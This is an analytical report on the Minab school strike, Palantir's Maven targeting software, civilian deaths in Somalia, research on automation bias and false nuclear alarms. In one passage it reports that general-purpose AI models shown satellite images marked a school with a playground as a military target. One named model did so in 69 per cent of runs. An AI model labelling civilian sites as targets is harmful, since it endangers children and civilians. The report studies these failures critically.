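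### Software, records, pace and staff cuts

The original error was in the records. People labelled the site as military and left the label unchanged for about nine years after the walls went up, with no pressure from this war for nearly all of that time. Headlines that blame AI for the strike are therefore misleading about where the mistake began. But planners have to expect outdated entries in any large target database, so it matters just as much why nobody caught this one in February 2026.

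The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven, which may have contributed in two ways. Staff may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. The software also produced the list so quickly that people spent less time on each entry and were less likely to notice something odd. Bloomberg could not establish why the staff expected Maven to find stale data.

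Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and a spokesperson said there was no evidence that the company's software was to blame for the strike. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir's answer is convincing if the charge is that Maven malfunctioned, since the software seems to have processed the record it received, but less so if the charge is that the product gave users a false sense of security. The Pentagon could help settle this by showing what was on the screen, especially whether the entry for Minab included the date it was last checked.

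After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many they had caught or missed. The addition suggests that a check roughly like the one the staff had imagined was technically possible, though it does not prove that the company was at fault.

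The order to hit so many targets at once left less time to finalise each one. Yet the school was a fixed building whose record had existed for years, so analysts could have reviewed it before the final days. Spending an hour on recent pictures of each of 1,000 fixed targets would take about 13 analysts two working weeks, and Centcom could surely have found that many. The pace would have made it hard to examine late additions to the target list, but a Guard naval base was an obvious target in any war with Iran.

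After an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021 because of a misidentification, the Biden administration built up teams to prevent civilian harm. They map the civilians around a target, estimate who is likely to be there and look for less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. At an hour per target, reviewing 1,000 targets would have taken ten people about 13 working days and one person six months.

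However, the officials said commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory, so commanders might have left out a team of ten as well. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the site. Massie, who introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth in November, accuses him more broadly of systematically dismantling rules meant to limit civilian casualties, and says this led to the strike.

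The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had not done "everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding covers Minab and a second strike the same day in Lamerd, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes and killed 22 people. The 18-page report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a senior administration official said that the United States does not target civilians.

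### Which single change would have stopped the strike

Correcting the label in the main database would almost certainly have prevented the strike, because planners would have seen the site listed as a school instead of a Guard facility. Linking the two intelligence systems would have been less certain to work, because a planner would still have had to open the analyst's note and realize that the site was a school. The note described modifications to the site, but Bloomberg's account does not establish that it used the word "school". A planner in a hurry could have read a note about new walls as a sign of construction at a naval base.

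More time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to look at the site, because a lawyer who reread the same outdated entry would probably have reached the same conclusion.

An automated check might have worked, depending on what the program did. The research company Vals AI gave 14 current AI models satellite images of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, one of which shows a playground with children, and asked them to mark or list military targets. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school building as a military target in 69 per cent of the ordinary runs, though results differed considerably between developers. These are general-purpose models, not Maven's detection software, and a request for targets implies that there are some to find. A much simpler program could compare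 each target's coordinates with a list of known schools, without needing to recognise a playground from above.

Most of the victims would have survived a strike at night, when the classrooms were empty, even if the site had still been mislabeled. Planners who believed they were attacking a Guard facility had no reason to consider school hours.

The most useful single change would probably have been a rule that someone must look at a recent picture of every fixed target before it goes on the final list. Such a rule would also catch other outdated entries, which correcting one label would not. The analyst who recorded the changes in 2019 noticed them without hindsight, although play markings are easier to see once everyone knows that the building was a school.

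### Somalia before and after Maven

Minab cannot show whether targeting software makes mistaken strikes more or less common, because it is one case. The monitoring group Airwars, which records civilian harm from military operations, tried to answer that question with the American news site The Intercept. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven's image recognition arrived there. The date, December 2017, comes from Katrina Manson's book. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) relays the counts, from which the third row of the table follows by division:

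| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike (minimum) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher average toll per strike for about 19. At the earlier average, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Shabibi points out that more strikes are consistent with Maven's purpose of finding more targets and attacking them faster. If Maven did cause the increase in strikes, about 35 deaths are attributable to it even if each strike was carried out as carefully as before.

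The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the risk per strike had not changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in four.

Early software could plausibly have made strikes less accurate. According to Manson, the first generation of Maven's models correctly detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times fewer than 10 per cent. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because Maven's developers had first trained the software on thousands of hours of drone video from that country. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson commented that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. An army may well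 accept more mistakes when it experiments in places where they attract little attention.

But the rules for strikes changed in the same period. In March 2017 Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement to be nearly certain that a strike would not harm civilians. Retired Brigadier General Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations in Africa at the time, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof about who could be a target "changed dramatically". The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on more of the work.

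Strikes were already increasing before Maven was in use. In an article preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than triple the previous year's number. Maven was in use for only the last few weeks of that year. Later figures also suggest that the number of strikes depended more on the president than on the software. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives 48 strikes in Somalia during Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Biden's four. Strikes therefore fell by about three quarters under Biden, although the Pentagon kept Maven.

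The two-year "before" period mixes about fifteen months under the stricter rules with nine under the looser ones. A better test would start in March 2017, when the looser rules began, and compare the nine months before Maven arrived with the months after. If one strike in five was already harming civilians in the summer of 2017, Maven cannot explain the higher rate. Even this comparison would be uncertain, because there were at most a few dozen strikes in those nine months.

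Changes in reporting also complicate the count. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, most of the information on strikes before 2019 comes from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. When Airwars took over the records, it added ground operations and newly released official documents. Its minimum for civilian deaths since 2007 was 71, compared with the Bureau's 10. Counting methods can therefore change the total more than Maven's arrival appears to have done. Airwars revised the earlier years too, so its changes alone do not create a difference between the two periods, but more thorough coverage of the later strikes by local journalists would.

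The official figures are not a useful check. US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur on 1 April 2018 had killed five "terrorists", then admitted a year later that two of the dead were a woman and a child. These were the first civilian deaths it had confirmed in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). For other incidents, the command released no strike record. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019) mentions a drone strike in the village of Illimey in early December 2017 that allegedly killed five civilians. Maven arrived that month, and the minimum count for the earlier period is only 25 deaths, so moving five of them to the later period would noticeably change the comparison.

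Journalists working with Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to review 884 American and coalition operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia between 2007 and May 2025. They linked the civilian toll to the rules of engagement, specifically the rules for authorising strikes and the amount of civilian harm that commanders may accept, according to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*. They also found the heaviest losses in night attacks, when a suspect may be easier to find at home but his family is there too. These findings are also correlations, and they do not rule out that software contributed.

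Shabibi concedes most of this. He names the changes in the rules, the chain of command and the use of contractors. He also calls it "nigh impossible" to establish the role of AI from a large sample, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He claims, more cautiously, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, and the Somali figures support that.

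### The vehicle at Barisha

The connection between Maven and civilian deaths is much more direct in one strike. In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to capture or kill Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends. Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven's image recognition detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

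The attack killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that they had bought coffee and pumpkin seeds on the road and were having fun when the helicopters came. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in Manson's book.

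Maven did well by the measure engineers use, because it found a vehicle that was there. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is in it or why it is driving past a raid. The commander had to work that out quickly while his troops were in danger, and he may have had other information that the military has not published. If Maven had missed the vehicle, as the observers did, the three men might well have got home. But the same detection could have saved American soldiers if the vehicle had been carrying fighters.

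### The claim that targeting software protects civilians

Palantir disputes that Maven endangers civilians. A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the company's "superior technology" is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", and that it helps the US military win wars responsibly and precisely. The published reply contains no figures on civilian harm. The closest thing to supporting evidence is the anonymous statement that Maven's new checks have caught some anomalies since Minab.

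Software could plausibly help protect civilians. Maven already marks no-strike zones, and a program can compare thousands of target records with new information overnight, which a small staff cannot do. Image recognition may also spot people a tired analyst has overlooked, such as children near a military target, and so give the commander a reason to wait. But better detection protects civilians only when someone also uses it to look for reasons not to fire. At Barisha, the vehicle that the analysts had overlooked became a target itself.

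The Somali figures do not disprove Palantir's claim either. Maven may have made strikes somewhat safer while the looser rules of 2017 made them more dangerous, and the total would still have risen if the rules had the larger effect. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules and against similar targets. They would also need a count of planned attacks that commanders called off because the software had shown them civilians, because Airwars' records do not include these attacks.

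## Experiments and surveys on people who act on automated advice

Officials who took part in the Minab inquiry said that some staff relied too much on Maven, but nobody can observe what would have happened that morning without the software. In experiments, researchers can make this kind of comparison by giving some people a machine's advice and others a human's advice or none, deliberately making some of the advice wrong, and counting the mistakes.

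Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine automation bias. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), as when an officer approves a strike on an excavator that software has labelled a tank, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). People can also reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

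### Missing what the machine does not flag

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early experiment that compared people who flew a basic flight simulator with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reports that 80 student volunteers took part, and that those with the computer had a much lower response rate than those who had only the flight instruments.

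The case against such aids depends on which events researchers count. *Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without an aid. The aid caused people to miss some events, so a general tendency towards complacency cannot explain the omissions. People with the aid did modestly better on all the other events.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises the share of events that people handle correctly from 90 to 95 per cent when it works, but lowers the share to 60 per cent when it fails. The aid improves the average if it fails in fewer than one event in seven. An army might still reject it if the failures were concentrated in the cases that matter most, such as schools with outdated records.

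In targeting, a reviewer can overlook a launcher that the software never detected, or assume that a record is current because the software did not flag it.

Professional experience does not reliably prevent these errors. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in scenarios that invited both kinds of error. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An officer who says after a strike that he checked the evidence may therefore be sincerely mistaken, much as members of the Vincennes crew remembered a descent that the ship's recordings do not show.

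### Reversing a decision to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people to act as drone operators. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each. Four had a symbol for enemies and four had a symbol for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The participant could change the answer, and then chose whether to fire a missile.

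The participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. The robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases and reversed the decision to kill in 61.9 per cent. Their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8 per cent, barely better than chance. The robot's physical presence made no difference. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer became 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

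The participants did, however, have some sense of when their first answers were wrong, so they were not simply obeying. The published averages imply that they gave up wrong answers about 72 per cent of the time and right answers about 53 per cent. Those who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it than those who changed it.

Whether this counts as bias depends on what participants could reasonably believe about the robot. Suppose a participant knows that she is right 72 per cent of the time and that her errors are independent of the robot's, and the robot disagrees with her. If she thinks it is guessing, her answer still has a 72 per cent chance of being right. If she thinks it is as accurate as she is, the chance falls to 50 per cent. If she thinks it is right 90 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 22 per cent, and she should always switch to the robot's answer.

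The robot had told participants that it could process images but made mistakes, and they never learned which answers were right. The experiment therefore shows that people readily trust an untested machine. It does not show that they ignore evidence in front of them, because the marked picture disappeared before the robot gave its opinion. An officer who receives only a label and a score is in a similar position to the participants.

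### Cadets, civilians and the same aircraft

In another experiment, participants could check some of the advice themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, had about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. The participants practised on five pictures and then judged ten more, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them that the recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in training.

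Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. That figure includes changes that improved the answer, so it measures the influence of the advice rather than error.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

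| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed answer to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Same error, as a share of wrong-advice rounds only (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classified as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Even the third row understates the problem, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer and so had nothing to change. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, cadets who started with the right answer gave it up in roughly 10 per cent of cases, and the public in about 35 per cent.

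Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the gap but say they cannot prove it. The cadets did much better during practice, getting 77 per cent right against the public's 52 per cent, though the gap remained after a statistical adjustment for this. They also took the test in May 2025, three years after the public did, and by then people their age had far more experience of AI.

The last row is probably not strong evidence of algorithm aversion, although Kahn and colleagues interpret it that way. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The 516 in the table must therefore include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. The advice was right in about half of them, or 258. Cadets could have rejected right advice 229 times only if they had first misidentified the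 aircraft in nearly nine out of ten of those rounds. Many of the 229 cases, and probably most, must be ones in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI gave the same answer, and the cadet kept it.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which tested a rebuilt version of a real targeting system's interface in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The legal scholar Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, wrote in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared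 when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky concludes that the study found no evidence of automation bias, but calls for caution because it is a single study with clear limitations. His result seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who approved Lavender's targets in 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts were probably wrong, and that the problem was how much uncertainty commanders accepted. But the result and the accounts could both be true, because participants in an experiment do not have a superior asking for more targets.

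A lower approval rate also doesn't show that people are checking the proposals, since someone who distrusts software may reject good and bad ones alike. To measure checking, researchers would need to include proposals they know to be wrong and see whether participants reject those more often than correct ones.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian experiment in which 81 officer trainees played the operator of a remote-controlled gun. They watched video clips in which a stranger approached Australian soldiers and produced a weapon or a harmless object, and they had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had a correct AI label, some had an incorrect one, and some had none.

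The labels had no significant effect. The first 54 trainees seemed to see the clips clearly enough not to need the labels, so the researchers blurred the clips for another 27, but the effect was still not significant. The trainees' own judgement of the clips was also unreliable. One series showed a person taking out an oddly shaped camera. Using a model, the researchers estimated that when the person wore military clothing and the label was wrong, trainees had a 32 per cent chance of correctly holding fire, or 20 per cent if the clip was blurred. The trainees were still very confident in their decisions, even the wrong ones.

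According to a related article from the Australian Army Research Centre, optimists and pessimists both assume that soldiers will pay attention to such tools. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that they will, but 27 people are too few to rule out a substantial effect. In one of the blurred situations, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label, and even that gap was not statistically significant.

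People may be especially reluctant to take moral advice from a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the robot's advice blindly, but people are poor at reporting how much they rely on a machine, as the pilots' false memories show.

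### Trust in surveys and approval in practice

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied officers' attitudes rather than their mistakes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint survey, which presents imaginary systems with randomly varied features to show which features change people's answers. His related work on battlefield systems varied nine features, according to Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

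Officers trusted AI in strategic decisions more if it had a non-lethal purpose, was more precise, remained under some human control or was subject to international oversight. They weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, which Lushenko takes as evidence against the claim that military personnel defer to machines uncritically.

Attitudes to AI are a poor guide to what officers will approve, so widespread scepticism in surveys does not rule out widespread use. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reported that service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a strong opponent. An earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023), warned that officers can approve such systems even if they do not trust them. An officer might do so because a commander expects it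 or the enemy has something similar.

### What makes people rely on the advice

People rely more on advice when the task is hard. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time on average and hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor visibility.

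Other researchers have studied time pressure and workload in missile and drone control. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, the engineer Mary Cummings and others asked people to match missiles to missions and changed the timing requirements towards the end. They expected people under time pressure to rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. A test of an aid for redirecting the US Navy's Tomahawk missiles in flight showed that more automation does not necessarily improve a controller's performance. In a simulation of one person controlling several drones, operators with a light workload used much the same strategies at every level of automated support.

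People also rely more on a machine with a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. More accurate software can still be safer overall, even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If 10 per cent of its proposals are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, 5 per cent of all proposals are uncaught mistakes. If 2 per cent are wrong and reviewers catch only a fifth of those, the figure falls to 1.6 per cent.

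In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand the technology. Skill at the task also mattered, as people who got every practice picture wrong changed their answers over 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores.

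The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the source had undergone extensive testing as when they said it was still in training, whether the source was human or AI. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in an army that described its systems honestly, but in the experiment the supposedly tested source was wrong just as often as the one in training. A developer's exaggerated claims could therefore mislead the officers who had learned to ask about testing.

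Automated advice may also influence people more when they see it before forming their own judgement. In the drone and aircraft experiments, people answered before they saw the advice, which gave them an opinion of their own to defend. A Maven user sees a yellow box around an object from the start, which probably makes it harder to form an independent view. These experiments may therefore underestimate how strongly targeting software influences its users. None of them directly compared showing advice before and after a person's first answer.

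### Short tasks without consequences

Most participants in this research have been civilians, students or trainees, and none of their decisions killed anyone. Cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the West Point survey and earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course mark. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but said the task did not model how armed forces identify targets.

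It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Officers who know that people will die may check more carefully than students in a laboratory. But they work for months under superiors who want results, and they get tired. In the aircraft task, half of the advice was wrong, so an attentive participant had good reason to stay suspicious. Someone who reviews proposals from software that is wrong once in 50 times may go a whole shift without seeing an error.

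The advice in the drone and aircraft experiments was also very simple, since a target was either friendly or hostile. These experiments reveal little about how often an officer would notice a gap in a language model's summary.

### When a person and a machine do better together

A person can improve on a machine's results only by choosing well when the two disagree. Suppose each is right 72 per cent of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 52 per cent of cases, and they disagree in 40 per cent. If the person picks the right answer in three quarters of the disagreements, the pair is right 82 per cent of the time. If the person settles disagreements by tossing a coin, the pair is right 72 per cent of the time, the same as either alone.

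A person finds it harder to improve on a machine's advice as the machine becomes more accurate. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and she is still right 72 per cent of the time, she must settle more than 78 per cent of their disagreements correctly to do better than she would by always accepting its answer. To do that, she needs information the machine lacks or time to look again.

Many people seem to use a cruder method. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* argues that they roughly average their own judgement with the machine's. Averaging works reasonably well if both are about equally good, but badly if one is much better. Lushenko cites research in which teams of humans and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. So adding a human reviewer does not necessarily make a system more accurate, though a state may want one for legal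 or moral reasons.

People also seem able to learn to use advice selectively. Horowitz and Kahn looked at participants who did badly during practice and were least confident in themselves. When these participants changed an answer on AI advice, those who knew little about AI were right about half the time, and those who knew a lot were right nearly 70 per cent of the time.

### Remedies and their cost in time

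Training is attractive because it takes no time away from the approval. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends qualification standards to ensure that users understand a system's limits. The West Point result is encouraging, but a proper test would randomly assign similar officers to different courses and then give them the same wrong advice.

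Telling people they will have to answer for their decisions seems less promising. Mosier and colleagues tried this with the pilots, and it had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and these pilots may simply have been more careful.

In the Israeli experiments, more detailed explanations made participants as willing to approve strikes proposed by the software as those proposed by human officers. That is an improvement if the strikes are sound, but it would be dangerous if the detail made bad proposals convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the best designs push users to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

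To make an independent first judgement, an analyst would have to assess the picture before seeing the software's label. At ten minutes a target, this would take 167 hours for 1,000 targets, or 21 analysts working one eight-hour shift. That is feasible for fixed targets, but often not for mobile ones. Judging first also has limits as a safeguard, since participants in the drone experiment gave their own answer first and still reversed it in most cases when the robot disagreed.

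A forced delay of two minutes per target takes less staff time, about 33 hours for 1,000 targets. But the delay is useful only if the officer can open the original data or ask for another look.

Armies could also plant errors, as airport security does when it inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert. If a unit hid 50 false targets among its proposals and the reviewers caught 30, it could estimate that they catch about 60 per cent of such errors, give or take 14 points. This is more informative than the overall rejection rate, because the unit knows which proposals were wrong. The reviewers would have 50 extra proposals to check, and the unit would have to ensure that none of the 20 they missed reached a weapon. This would be harder in systems that connect an approved target directly to a launcher.

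## The record of automation in nuclear warning and strategic command

Computers have helped to interpret warning data since about 1960, when the United States added radars to detect the ballistic missiles that SAGE could not stop, and every alarm of a nuclear attack since then has been false. Planting false alarms to test staff would be dangerous, because a mistake could start a nuclear war. American warning staff went through such a test by accident in 1979, when data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on their live screens.

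### From detection to launch order

The exact American procedure is secret, but former officials and launch officers have described its main steps. The times below are rough estimates for a missile fired from Russia, which would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States.

| Minutes after launch | Step | What software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engine | Filters out fires, sunlight and other heat sources |
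| 2 to 5 | Staff at the warning centre in Colorado judge whether it is an attack | Combines readings and predicts where the missile will land |
| 5 to 10 | Officers call the president and describe the options | Retrieves prepared plans and connects the call |
| About 10 | Ground radars pick up the warheads | Calculates their number and course |
| 10 to 20 | The president decides and confirms his identity with a code | Updates the estimate of the attack |
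| 20 to 25 | A command centre sends the order, and missile crews turn their keys | Encrypts, transmits and checks the order |
| 30 | The first warheads arrive | |

The land-based missiles create the deadline, because the enemy knows where their silos are. A president who wants to launch them before they are destroyed has to decide by about minute 20. If an enemy submarine fires from near the coast, its missile may arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which leaves almost no time to decide. The president can also wait, since American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate later.

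No other official has to approve the president's order. But the president sees an assessment and a few prepared options rather than the satellite's readings, and depends on the warning staff to have checked those readings.

### Four false alarms and a research rocket

On 5 October 1960 a new radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack from the Soviet Union. Eric Schlosser's history *Command and Control* (2013) puts the computer's stated certainty at 99.9 per cent. The radar had detected the moon rising over Norway. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, compared with about 0.03 seconds from a missile 4,000 kilometres away, and the equipment treated the late echoes as coming from more recent pulses. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the Canadian deputy commander of the North American warning centre, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was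 in New York, which made an attack on the United States that day very unlikely. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from the moon.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning centre, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. Someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live computer. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president aboard. Staff contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, found that none had detected a missile, and ended the alarm within about six minutes. The screens in all three places had agreed because they showed data from the same computer. The Air Force then built a separate site for testing to keep exercise data out of the live system.

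On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers changed at random, the Pentagon's screens did not match Strategic Air Command's, and the sensors showed no launches. The warning centre constantly sent out test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later.

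Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated these alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1980. They counted about 150 alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for staff to assess as possible attacks, and four that led commanders to raise the alert level of bomber or missile crews.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983. A new satellite system called Oko reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more, and the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system had been rushed into service. Operators watching the satellite's pictures saw no rocket plume, and ground radars detected nothing, though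 they would have needed several more minutes to detect a missile. Investigators concluded that the satellite had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds.

Petrov is the main source for what happened in the room, and he later said he had been only about half sure. He could not launch anything himself, and some specialists on Soviet forces think his superiors would have waited for radar confirmation even if he had passed on the warning as genuine. But he did not need to be certain to do his job well, and a program that forwarded every high-reliability alarm would have forwarded this one.

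In January 1995 Russian radars detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It carried instruments for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike, before the rocket's course showed that it was not heading for Russia. The sensors had correctly detected a real rocket, so better image recognition would not have prevented the alarm.

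In all five cases, people checked the alarm against information from outside the system that raised it, such as Khrushchev's presence in New York or a telephone call to a radar site. These cases do not show how often people would catch a false alarm in a severe crisis, when an attack would seem plausible and the enemy's leader would probably not be visiting the United States.

### How likely an alarm is to be real

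Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. In a quiet period, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000. Over 10 million days, the system would produce:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000
- Chance that an alarm means an attack: 99 ÷ 10,099 = about 1 per cent

In a crisis, the daily chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000. The same system would then produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be true.

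Nobody knows the real daily chance of a nuclear attack, so these figures only illustrate the calculation. The assumed false-alarm rate may be too low. The United States had four serious false alarms in 18 months across 1979 and 1980, or about one every 137 days. A crisis could also raise the rate, because armies then move missiles, fire conventional rockets and jam each other's sensors.

As with the vehicle on the road, a second sensor helps a lot only if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. The table assumes the second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks.

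| After the first alarm | Chance of attack, quiet period | Chance of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No second sensor | 1% | 50% |
| Second sensor agrees, errors independent | 91% | 99.9% |
| Second sensor agrees, but repeats 1 in 10 of the first's false alarms | 9% | 91% |
| Second sensor agrees, but repeats all of the first's false alarms | 1% | 50% |
| Second sensor sees nothing, errors independent | 0.01% | 1% |

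For this reason, American warning staff look for confirmation from both satellites and radars. Satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio pulses, so sunlit clouds that cause a false satellite warning would not also cause one on radar, and the satellites would not repeat a false radar warning caused by the moon. But both kinds of data pass through computers, where a fault or an intruder can make the sensors appear to agree, as the 1979 test data did.

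The last row shows the value of waiting for independent radars. If they detect nothing when they should, an alarm that had an even chance of being real is almost certainly false. In the American timeline, the wait is about ten minutes, or half the time before the president has to decide.

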